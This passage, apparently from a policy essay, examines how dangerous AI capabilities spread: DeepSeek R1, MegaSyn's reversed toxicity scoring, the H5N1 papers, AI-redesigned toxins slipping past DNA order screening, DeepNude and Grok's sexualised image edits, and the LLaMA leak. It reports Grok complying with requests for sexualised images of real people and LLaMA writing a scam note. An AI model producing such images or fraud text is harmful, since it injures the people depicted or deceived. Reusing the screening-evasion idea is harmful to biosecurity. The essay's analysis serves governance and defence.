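The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, four months later. It had already released a preview that *Reasoning Revealed* describes as comparable to the preview version of o1. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. The UK's AI Security Institute has since measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and four months is at the short end of its range.

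DeepSeek published both the weights and the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and simple rules gave each one a reward, r, mainly for reaching the correct result. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others in its group:

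advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Over 10,400 rounds, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and further stages of training to make R1.

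Some Americans suspected that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of this but gave no details (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek later told the referees of its paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had probably been trained on some AI-written text from the web.

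One of those referees, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he could not be completely sure whether DeepSeek had copied examples. But other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested to him that DeepSeek's recipe worked well enough without them. Those attempts are better evidence than either company's word. They show that DeepSeek didn't need copied examples, but it could still have used them.

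### Inspiration, method or parallel work

R1 could have arrived quickly even without copying. DeepSeek may have started or expanded the project because o1 showed that the approach worked. It may have used the few technical hints OpenAI gave. Or it may have been on track to reach the same result regardless of o1.

The length of the gap cannot settle this, as a calculation based on Commey's model of withholding shows. Commey treats each route to a capability (independent research, theft, distillation and so on) as having a constant chance of success per unit of time. An actor obtains the capability as soon as any one route succeeds. The rates of the routes add up, so the expected wait is

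1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

where each λ is the rate of one route. Suppose a laboratory's own research has a rate of 0.5 per year, which means an expected wait of two years. A rival's announcement then opens a second route, imitation, with a rate of 1.5. The total is now 2 and the expected wait falls to six months, so the announcement has saved eighteen months on average. Even so, in a quarter of cases (0.5 / 2) the laboratory's own research succeeds first.

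Suppose instead that the laboratory's own research had a rate of 2 all along and the announcement made no difference. The expected wait is again six months, so an outsider who knows only the two release dates cannot tell whether the announcement had a large effect or none. The model also assumes that the routes are independent, but cheaper chips or a new open-source tool can speed up all of them at once.

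Records from before the announcement are more useful. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, recalled that the Gopher team began scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, months before the GPT-3 paper, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". So DeepMind seems to have been working on Gopher in parallel, and GPT-3's success sped up that work. If Irving is right, it would be a mistake to count all seven months as the time DeepMind needed to respond to GPT-3.

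DeepSeek's researchers had also introduced the algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1, and rumours that OpenAI was working on a reasoning model had circulated for about a year. o1 therefore probably did not give DeepSeek the whole idea, but without it DeepSeek might not have committed as much computing power to the idea as early as it did. Records of how the company divided its chips between projects before and after o1's release on 12 September 2024 would be much better evidence of o1's influence.

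Copied details suggest that a model's builders drew on the published method. EleutherAI used GPT-3's settings, which is clear evidence that the GPT-3 paper helped. OpenAI's announcement of o1 contained no such settings, so its text can have given DeepSeek little beyond the general approach and the encouraging results. The Brown students' project is the easiest to explain, because they said why they began and which published materials they used. GPT-2 inspired the project, and its paper helped the students carry it out, but without OpenAI's announcement they would have had nothing to replicate.

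An experiment with AI models could separate these effects more cleanly, and it would be practical because a researcher can run the same model hundreds of times from the same starting point. The researcher would use problems first solved after the model's training data ends. Some runs would include only the problem, some would add the fact that it had been solved, and some would also add an outline of the solution. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of knowing that a solution exists, and comparing the last two would measure what the method adds. Because these runs assign the problem, they wouldn't show whether that knowledge affects the choice to start, so the researcher would also have to let the model select from several problems.

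## Toxic molecules and bird flu: publishing a dangerous result

OpenAI could publish a paper about GPT-2 while withholding the full model. In chemistry and biology, the paper itself can be dangerous because it may explain how to make something harmful. Researchers therefore have to decide what to leave out and whom to warn before they publish.

### An overnight search for poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for drugs for rare diseases. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons threats asked the company to talk about how someone might misuse such software. "The thought had never previously struck us," its researchers wrote, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

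The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them. A molecule normally loses points if the program predicts that it is toxic, but the researchers made it gain points instead. Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist there, told Chemistry World that they had the idea within five minutes of talking it over. He left the program running overnight. It produced 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

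Some of these were known chemical weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Rosenzweig, 2022) quotes the researchers as writing that the training data had not included them. Many others were new, and the model predicted that they would be more toxic than any publicly known agent. Rediscovering real weapons is good evidence that the program was searching in the right area, but much weaker evidence that the new molecules are as toxic as predicted. Nobody has measured their toxicity, and Urbina expected some of the predictions to be wrong.

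Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins described the work in a short commentary, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). They gave the number of molecules, the running time, the general idea of reversing the score and a chart of predicted lethality. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, notes that they withheld the operational detail. They made none of the molecules, and after seeing the predictions they decided not to narrow the list further, even on a computer.

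The researchers also remarked that they could easily erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. Publishing the commentary spread some of that knowledge. They kept the list of molecules private, but the idea can be stated in one sentence, and anyone with similar software and data could produce another list.

### Who learned something new

In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) wrote that practically everyone in computational drug design already knew such a model could be run in reverse, and put the cost at about $100 of rented computing. That seems to contradict the researchers' own account, but both could be right. The researchers had never asked how their software could do harm, but once they did, they had an answer in five minutes. Someone who wants a poison starts with that question, so the idea was probably new mainly to people who had no intention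 of using it. Shahar Avin, who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge, told Chemistry World that he was less surprised by the finding than by how much it shocked drug researchers.

Von Csefalvay also objects that predicting toxicity is a small part of making a weapon. The models cannot reliably judge whether a molecule is practical to manufacture, and a weapon has to meet many requirements besides being poisonous. Existing agents are already lethal enough for anyone who wants to use them, and existing antidotes would work equally well against new agents of the same type. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* adds that the obstacles between a design and a product, which partly explain why AI alone has not delivered miracle drugs, should also hinder the development of poisons.

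Rosenzweig, a former US homeland security official, disagrees. Drug companies routinely turn computer designs into real substances, and he sees no reason why this should be less feasible for toxic ones. The researchers warned that many firms make chemicals to order with few checks. But a drug company has laboratories and suppliers, and it can fail repeatedly without having to hide its work. The program speeds up the design of molecules, which was already quick, but someone still has to make and test them. Suppose that one in 100 of the 40,000 molecules is as toxic as the model predicted. The list would then contain 400 dangerous molecules, but someone with no other information would have to make and test about 100 molecules from the list to find one.

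In the earlier formula, the demonstration hardly changed f for specialists, had little effect on s, and offered an attacker little extra V because known weapons are close substitutes. The chemist Jeffrey Kovac made the last point to Chemistry World, doubting that even more toxic compounds would make "any qualitative difference". Von Csefalvay accepts that a substance outside existing controls would interest attackers, but he thought current models gave no help in finding one. This part of his argument is the most likely to have become outdated since 2022. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* notes that language models can automate harder tasks when developers build them into agents.

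The demonstration was more useful to people trying to prevent misuse. The researchers briefed the White House science office and proposed a hotline for reporting suspicious work, better ethical training, and access to such models only through a server that limits what users can request. Restricting MegaSyn doesn't restrict other tools, though, and machine learning in chemistry is increasingly open to anyone with a computer and basic coding skills. Ethical training may not do much on its own either. *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Evans, 2022) argues that whether scientists ask if a tool could do harm depends as much on institutions, economics and politics as on the science.

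Newspapers and magazines ran alarming headlines about the paper. This publicity was a risk, because public warnings have drawn terrorists' interest to biological weapons before. A quieter paper might have reached drug researchers just as well. But the authors revealed very little that an attacker could use, so publishing the warning was probably reasonable.

### Bird flu results that were public before the papers

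In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use to model spread among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier called the result "very bad news" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different experiment. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*, but the press was covering the story before either journal published the work.

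The US government, which had funded both studies, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. The board could only advise. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced on 20 December that the board had recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) calls this unprecedented.

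The journals would consider withholding details only if the government found a way to give the full papers to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Four months later the government was still looking for one, so the only options were to publish the details to everyone or restrict them severely, for example by classifying them.

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some revision. By then it had received a classified security briefing and heard that the genetic details could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. It had also learned that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways, which was much less alarming than the early headlines. Michael Osterholm, one of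 the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road", according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. The new evidence may have been enough to change the majority's minds, but redaction was a poor alternative anyway because there was no way to share the details selectively.

Redaction could have protected only the data. It could not have removed the idea hazard, because everyone who followed the news already knew that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. Two teams had succeeded by different routes, which suggests that another expert flu laboratory could have done it without the papers, though an amateur probably would have failed even with them. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that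 received extensive instructions and samples for producing an anthrax weapon and still needed five years. Its staff made progress only after the weapon's designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years.

Redaction would therefore have mattered most for groups in between, with trained biologists and decent laboratories but no experience of this kind of work. There may be few such groups, but a pandemic could do so much harm that even a small reduction in its probability would be worth a lot. This is the best argument for the six dissenters' position. Under the board's own guidelines, a finding is too dangerous to publish, whatever its benefits, if it would let people with little skill cause mass harm against which no good countermeasures exist.

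### What the research pause achieved

On 20 January 2012, between the board's two decisions, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012) explains that they would also stop working with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They later extended the pause, and it lasted a year. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier acknowledged the organisers had worried that a government might stop the research.

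The pause reduced the chance of an accident, because a laboratory can't release new strains it hasn't made. It did not stop information about the earlier strains from spreading, and its terms were not meant to. The main finding had already been public for four months by January, and both papers came out in full later that year.

Accidents were a realistic worry. In 2014 US government laboratories reported several, including one in which staff contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. None involved deliberately enhanced viruses, but they led the government to stop funding a wider group of experiments that October, including some on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It made an exception for work urgently needed for public health or national security.

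The 2012 pause also gave officials time to write rules, though it is unclear how much they needed it. Epstein (2025) shows in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the first new policy, in March 2012, revived a 2007 recommendation and did not directly address the H5N1 dispute. A framework written for H5N1 came in February 2013, a month after the pause ended. Officials had discussed a draft in December 2012 with flu researchers, who cited that meeting as one reason for resuming work.

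The framework set seven conditions for funding such experiments, including that the virus could arise naturally, that no safer method would answer the same question, and that the researchers expect to share their results widely. A department above the funding agency has to approve each project. In effect, the government began deciding which experiments to pay for instead of which finished results to hide. That makes sense because in 2011 the reviewers saw the papers only after Fouchier had announced the result. The weakness is that these rules apply only to research the US government pays for, and Epstein notes that this was still true of the policy it adopted in 2024.

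Nobody outside the field decided when the voluntary pause had achieved its purpose. In October 2012 three of its leading signatories published *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012), arguing that experienced professionals had carefully analysed the risks, and that some countries had already met the conditions for resuming and others were close. They may have been right, but they were also the people who most wanted to resume the research.

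### Repairing the screening before publishing

Companies that make DNA to order check their orders because DNA can carry the instructions for a dangerous protein. Their software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known threats. AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different but the protein, if the design works, still does the same thing.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann worked with the protein designer David Baker on a test for a workshop that October. They used AI to redesign a known toxin on a computer and submitted the resulting sequences to four DNA companies. Almost all the sequences passed the screening, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). At the workshop Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told them they probably shouldn't distribute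 their paper.

They then worked with the companies and other experts on a repair. The German technology site heise online reports that in the full test, the researchers used an open-source AI tool to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems. Thousands of variants got through. The team then helped to update the software and tested it again. Donlon, writing for the engineering site GlobalSpec, reports that the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* only once this work was done, two years after the workshop.

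The early failure rate and the 97% come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure the improvement. The early trial used one toxin, while the later figure covers only the variants the researchers considered most dangerous. The sequences were computer predictions, and the researchers do not know how the proteins would behave in reality, so some of the 3% that the systems missed may not be working toxins. The improvement is still large, and the screening companies had it before the publicity could alert anyone who might exploit the gap.

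Silence has its own risk, since others could have found the same gap with the same open-source tools. Commey's model of withholding, described in the GPT-2 case, gives a rough way to compare the options. Suppose outsiders would take four years on average to find the gap, a rate of 0.25 per year, and a quiet repair takes two years. The chance that one of them finds it before the repair is finished is

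1 − e^(−0.25 × 2) ≈ 39%

If nobody publishes the gap, an outsider would know about it for an average of roughly five months of the two years, counting the cases in which nobody finds it. Publishing immediately would tell everyone on the first day. If the publicity got the gap repaired in six months, attackers could use it for about as long either way, but publishing would reveal it to every reader instead of one outsider. Staying quiet is therefore better here unless publicity makes the repair much faster. It is worse if the companies would otherwise ignore the problem.

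The published paper describes the weakness and the repair, but the most sensitive data and code are behind tiered access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, considers applications from researchers, with stricter conditions for more hazardous material. The US government could not set up a similar system for the bird flu papers in 2012. Reviewers may turn away people with good reasons to ask, and anyone who gets the data could leak it. According to the National Academies, the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall has stressed that scientists need to share findings for knowledge to advance. Tiered access at least lets other screening companies test their software without the test set being posted online.

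The repair also has limits. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that screening companies look for known proteins of concern, and that it is harder to predict which entirely new ones would be dangerous. Screening orders also doesn't cover customers who own synthesis equipment. James Diggans, one of the paper's authors, suggested in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that equipment makers could vet their buyers, citing a 2023 US executive order that encouraged this. President Trump had revoked that executive order in January 2025.

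The NSABB had already suggested in 2012 that it might be right to delay publishing a finding until countermeasures were widely available. This was practical for DNA orders because a few companies could fix the problem with a software update. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion paper, calls synthesis a "key choke point" between a digital design and a physical protein. Anthropic took the same approach in 2026 when it gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fouchier and Kawaoka could not do this, because protecting people against a new flu virus means developing, making and distributing vaccines and drugs. A delay long enough for that would have kept the details from the health officials who wanted to use them to watch for the virus.

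## DeepNude and Grok: image features withdrawn after misuse

DeepNude, in 2019, and the image editing in the chatbot Grok, in late 2025, both made fake sexual images of real people. Both opened to the public without comparable precautions, and nobody dealt with their misuse until afterwards. People who had downloaded DeepNude still had working copies after its makers withdrew it, whereas Grok was a hosted model.

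### DeepNude and its copies

DeepNude turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in a few seconds. Its creator, an anonymous programmer using the name Alberto, charged $50 for it, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*, and also offered a free version. Few people had heard of it until 26 June 2019, when the technology site Motherboard wrote about it. The next day, Cole (2019) reported in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* that Alberto was shutting it down.

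According to Business Insider, so many people rushed to try DeepNude that they overloaded its servers. Its makers took the app offline and promised to be back within days, but then announced that it was gone for good because people were too likely to misuse it. "Surely some copies of DeepNude will be shared on the web," they wrote, but they did not want to be the ones selling it.

DeepNude's makers were right that copies would circulate. While it was online, the site had 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads, according to SBS's *‘I felt violated’*. AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) reported that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image abuse, wished there were a way to disable all those versions. In mid-July, Poynter (2019) found the code still available on a popular code-hosting site. SBS also reports that other people reverse-engineered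 the software, that copycat sites appeared, and that the makers sold the licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000, despite having said they did not want to sell it.

Motherboard's article led the makers to withdraw the app within a day, but it presumably also brought most of the visitors. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Without the article, fewer people would have had a copy, but the app would have stayed on sale.

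By 2020, a version of DeepNude was available that was easier to use than the original. *Automating Image Abuse* (2020), by Sensity, a company that tracks deepfakes, described a bot (an automated account) on the messaging app Telegram as "an evolution" of DeepNude. The bot was free and worked on a phone. The bot's network had 101,080 members, according to BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea*, slightly more than the number of DeepNude downloads.

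*Can the law stop internet bots from undressing you* (Pattinson and Basu, 2020) reports that Sensity had found at least 104,852 fake nudes in public channels by the end of July 2020. One woman can appear in several of these images, and the count excludes any that users kept private. BuzzFeed News reports that users had uploaded photos of over 680,000 women to the bot. If both figures are right, at most about 15% of those women had a fake in the public channels, and the rest had even less chance of finding out that they had been targeted.

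### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has been part of his social network, X, since December 2024. In December 2025 xAI let users edit images with it. They could publicly ask Grok to alter a photo someone else had posted, and the result appeared in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that an abuser previously had to find a tool, obtain a photo, make the fake in private and then distribute it somewhere else, whereas on X all of this took one request.

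Several groups tried to measure what followed. Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*, studied a sample of images for the non-profit AI Forensics. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports an estimate by Copyleaks, which makes AI-detection software. TechSpot reports an estimate by the researcher Genevieve Oh. The New York Times (2026) did its own review. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

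| Estimate | Period | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images made by Grok | 53% showed people in minimal attire, 81% of them presenting as women |
| Copyleaks, in Indicator | 31 December | The image stream it could observe | About one non-consensual sexualised image a minute |
| Oh, in TechSpot | 24 hours in early January | Images made by Grok | 85% sexualised, thousands an hour |
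| The New York Times | Nine days | A conservative review of Grok's posts | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, sexualised images of women |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 11 days | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 images, scaled up to 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million, sexualised images of adults and children |

The two largest estimates agree fairly well on how many images Grok posted, since 1.8 million is 41% of about 4.4 million. They differ mainly in what they counted. CCDH included men and children. It did not look at users' prompts, so its total mixes altered photos of real people with images Grok invented from a text description, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. Copyleaks counted only images it considered non-consensual, in what was presumably a small part of the stream. Its rate is about 190 times lower than CCDH's.

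CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. This estimate is less certain than the others because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample.

So the number of real people affected is unknown. Even if only a tenth of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed real women who had not consented, Grok would have posted more such images in nine days than Sensity found in the Telegram bot's public channels.

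### How xAI restricted the feature

By 3 January a post from Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards", according to Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). On 9 January X limited image editing to paying users. Futurism (2026) objected that those users could carry on as before, and cited a Wired report that Grok's website still produced sexualized images for free. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. These measures did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant, according to Politico reporting cited in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

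DeepNude's makers took a day to withdraw their whole product, while xAI took about two weeks to restrict one feature, one entry point at a time. xAI may have lacked the staff to go faster. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

Governments reacted quickly at first. By early January, France, the UK, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were investigating. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal case on 12 January, two days before X announced the technical measures, and the threat of penalties may have led X to act sooner. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that the regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater,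 and can ask a court to block a site.

Decisions have taken much longer. Ofcom narrowed its case in October to X's duties on illegal content, but had not issued a provisional finding by early December. The European Commission's investigation, opened in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, was also unresolved. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok.

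### How many new images the restrictions prevented

CCDH's total averages out to about 270,000 sexualised images a day. Another month at that rate would have produced roughly 8 million more. The craze would probably have faded without a restriction, but even at a tenth of that rate Grok would have made about 27,000 a day, so a restriction that worked well would have prevented many images.

The limits did not stop all the misuse. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after X had introduced both sets of limits. X had refused their earlier request for data under the Digital Services Act. In 50,041 of the conversations, Grok had made an image that they could still analyse. An AI model picked out 2,643 suspicious cases, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of them a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of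 a real person and Grok had complied. That is 3.05% of the image conversations, or 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person shown. The share was in the low single digits on most days and slightly above 6% on one.

Comparing this 3% with CCDH's 65% does not show that the restrictions removed most of the problem, because CCDH counted every sexualised image, whoever it showed, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with a real person and an explicit request. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, so they do not know whether the rate rose or fell. They also saw only public conversations, so their figures exclude private use of Grok.

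### Removing images already made

X still had to find and delete the images people had already made with Grok, and it did not do this thoroughly. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reports CCDH's finding that 29% of the sexualised images of minors remained after the January restrictions.

Asking for removal did not always help victims either. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers reported intimate images to X. Over three weeks, X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity but promptly removed those reported as copyright violations, which suggests that it could act quickly when it had a strong enough legal reason.

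The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, provides such a reason. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them promptly when notified. The removal requirement took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after the ban on publishing, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

The law can make a large platform remove an image, which matters a lot when the victim's friends and employer would see it there. It can also deter people who would share an image under their own name. But it can't remove copies from people's phones, and deleting an image doesn't undo the distress or make people forget it. Removal also starts with a notice, so somebody has to know that the image exists. Most of the women whose photos went into the Telegram bot presumably never knew. Grok's images were at least public,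 and were often posted in reply to the victim's own post.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make such images, reports that users know the law covers platforms and people who share the images, but not people who request them, teach others to make them or promote the tools.

Three weeks after the removal duty began, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on Grok's platform. This isn't necessarily a breach, because platforms may not have received a notice about them. British rules go further and require platforms to act before a victim complains. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes spreading.

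### Demand that moved to other tools

A user whom Grok refuses can go to a "nudify" service, a website, app or bot built to make fake nudes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes these services as a rapidly growing multi-million-dollar business. Two studies from 2025 examined samples of 20 popular websites and 29 apps, so the full number of services is larger. Some users can also run altered versions of open-weight image models on their own computers. *Sexualized images on X* (Marsh) points out that the problem of AI-generated sexual images made without consent extended well beyond Grok on X, so users there did not have to go far to find alternatives.

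People who make these images have moved to another site before. In February 2018 Reddit banned a face-swapped pornography forum that had over 90,000 subscribers, and many of them went to a site called MrDeepFakes. That site closed in May 2025 when a service provider dropped it, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other sites after the new law and the closure. They used posts in other pornographic categories on each site to estimate how much fake sexual image activity there would have been without those two events. Activity rose above that estimate on all three sites and stayed there, and some of the contributors were new.

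This is decent evidence that the law and the closure did not suppress the activity on those three sites, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the increase. Activity on one site began rising before either event, and AI image tools improved throughout 2025, which would have increased AI fakes relative to other pornography in any case. The removal duty was also not yet in force. The data ends in September 2025, before Grok's image editing, so it cannot show how many of Grok's users switched to something else in January.

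### Why withdrawal can still help

Many of those users probably did not switch. DeepNude had made it common knowledge years earlier that such images were feasible (f in the earlier formula), so xAI's feature proved little that was new. Instead, it lowered C, the cost of trying, almost to zero for everyone on X. Suppose a bored user values a fake image at 2, a determined harasser values it at 50, and both are certain to succeed. If the cost is 1, both will make the image. If a restriction raises the cost to 5, because they now have to find and pay for a nudify service, only the harasser will.

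The size of the January surge suggests that there were many bored users. The New York Times found that Grok produced more sexualised images in a few days than other deepfake websites had in their entire collections. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a lifetime total of 48,734 posts for MrDeepFakes. A post can contain several images, and many of Grok's images were less explicit than those on dedicated sites, but the difference is too large for these factors to explain fully. Most of the people who used Grok this way had apparently not looked for the dedicated sites, although those were available to anyone who did.

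The people who continued after the restrictions seem more determined. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users. The 170 users who had made more than one image accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. One would expect this if most casual users had stopped, but without figures from December, nobody can be sure the pattern was different then.

Restrictions therefore protect people least when their abuser is persistent. Fontana and colleagues classed 23% of the people targeted as private individuals, though the model that sorted them was right only about half the time. Someone who targets a private person may well know them, and so have a particular reason to look for another tool.

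From 2 December 2026, the EU prohibits AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers general systems that companies sell without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*), so it applies to chatbots like Grok as well as to nudify apps. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

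Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. In mid-2026 officials had still not settled how national authorities and the EU's AI Office would divide enforcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. If they do enforce the ban, it will probably affect large companies most, because a company like xAI has revenue to lose and millions of casual users, while an anonymous seller can close one site and open another.

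## LLaMA and other open models that were leaked or deleted

In early 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. The weights leaked about a week later, and anyone could download them. Meta could then only ask websites to remove copies, whereas xAI could restrict Grok because the model ran on xAI's own servers.

### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It matched or outperformed much larger models such as GPT-3, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Researchers had to apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Those it approved could study and retrain the models on their own computers.

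The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reported that someone posted a torrent link to the LLaMA models on the message board 4chan on 3 March. Torrent users download pieces of a file from each other, so there was no central server to shut down. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to its own code page.

A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended the company's approach. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta was now "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still had no real access while any malicious actor who looked for the model could get it.

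Seventeen days after the leak, a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its copies, 403 repositories in total. That made LLaMA harder to find, but the torrent did not depend on GitHub.

In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling the leak predictable and complaining that Meta had done little to stop the model from helping criminals (US Senate, 2023). OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be from someone's son who needed money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead. That would have given researchers less freedom to examine and alter it.

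Critics of the Senate letter told VentureBeat that it endangered open-source AI (*Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*). Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. On 18 July 2023 Meta published the weights of a better model, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. Llama 3 followed in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025.

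If Meta would have released Llama 2 on the same day anyway, the leak gave the public a model of roughly this quality four and a half months early. It is unclear whether the leak influenced Meta's decision. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had already called open models key to the company's commercial success, so Meta might have released Llama 2 openly even without the leak.

### Stanford's Alpaca

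The original LLaMA was good at continuing a text but poor at following instructions. Ten days after the leak, a Stanford team showed how to fix this. The researchers started with 175 tasks and answers written by people. They gave samples of these to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's hosted models, which wrote 52,000 similar examples. Then they trained the smallest LLaMA model on those examples and called the result Alpaca. The process, a simple form of distillation, cost under $600, most of it for the examples.

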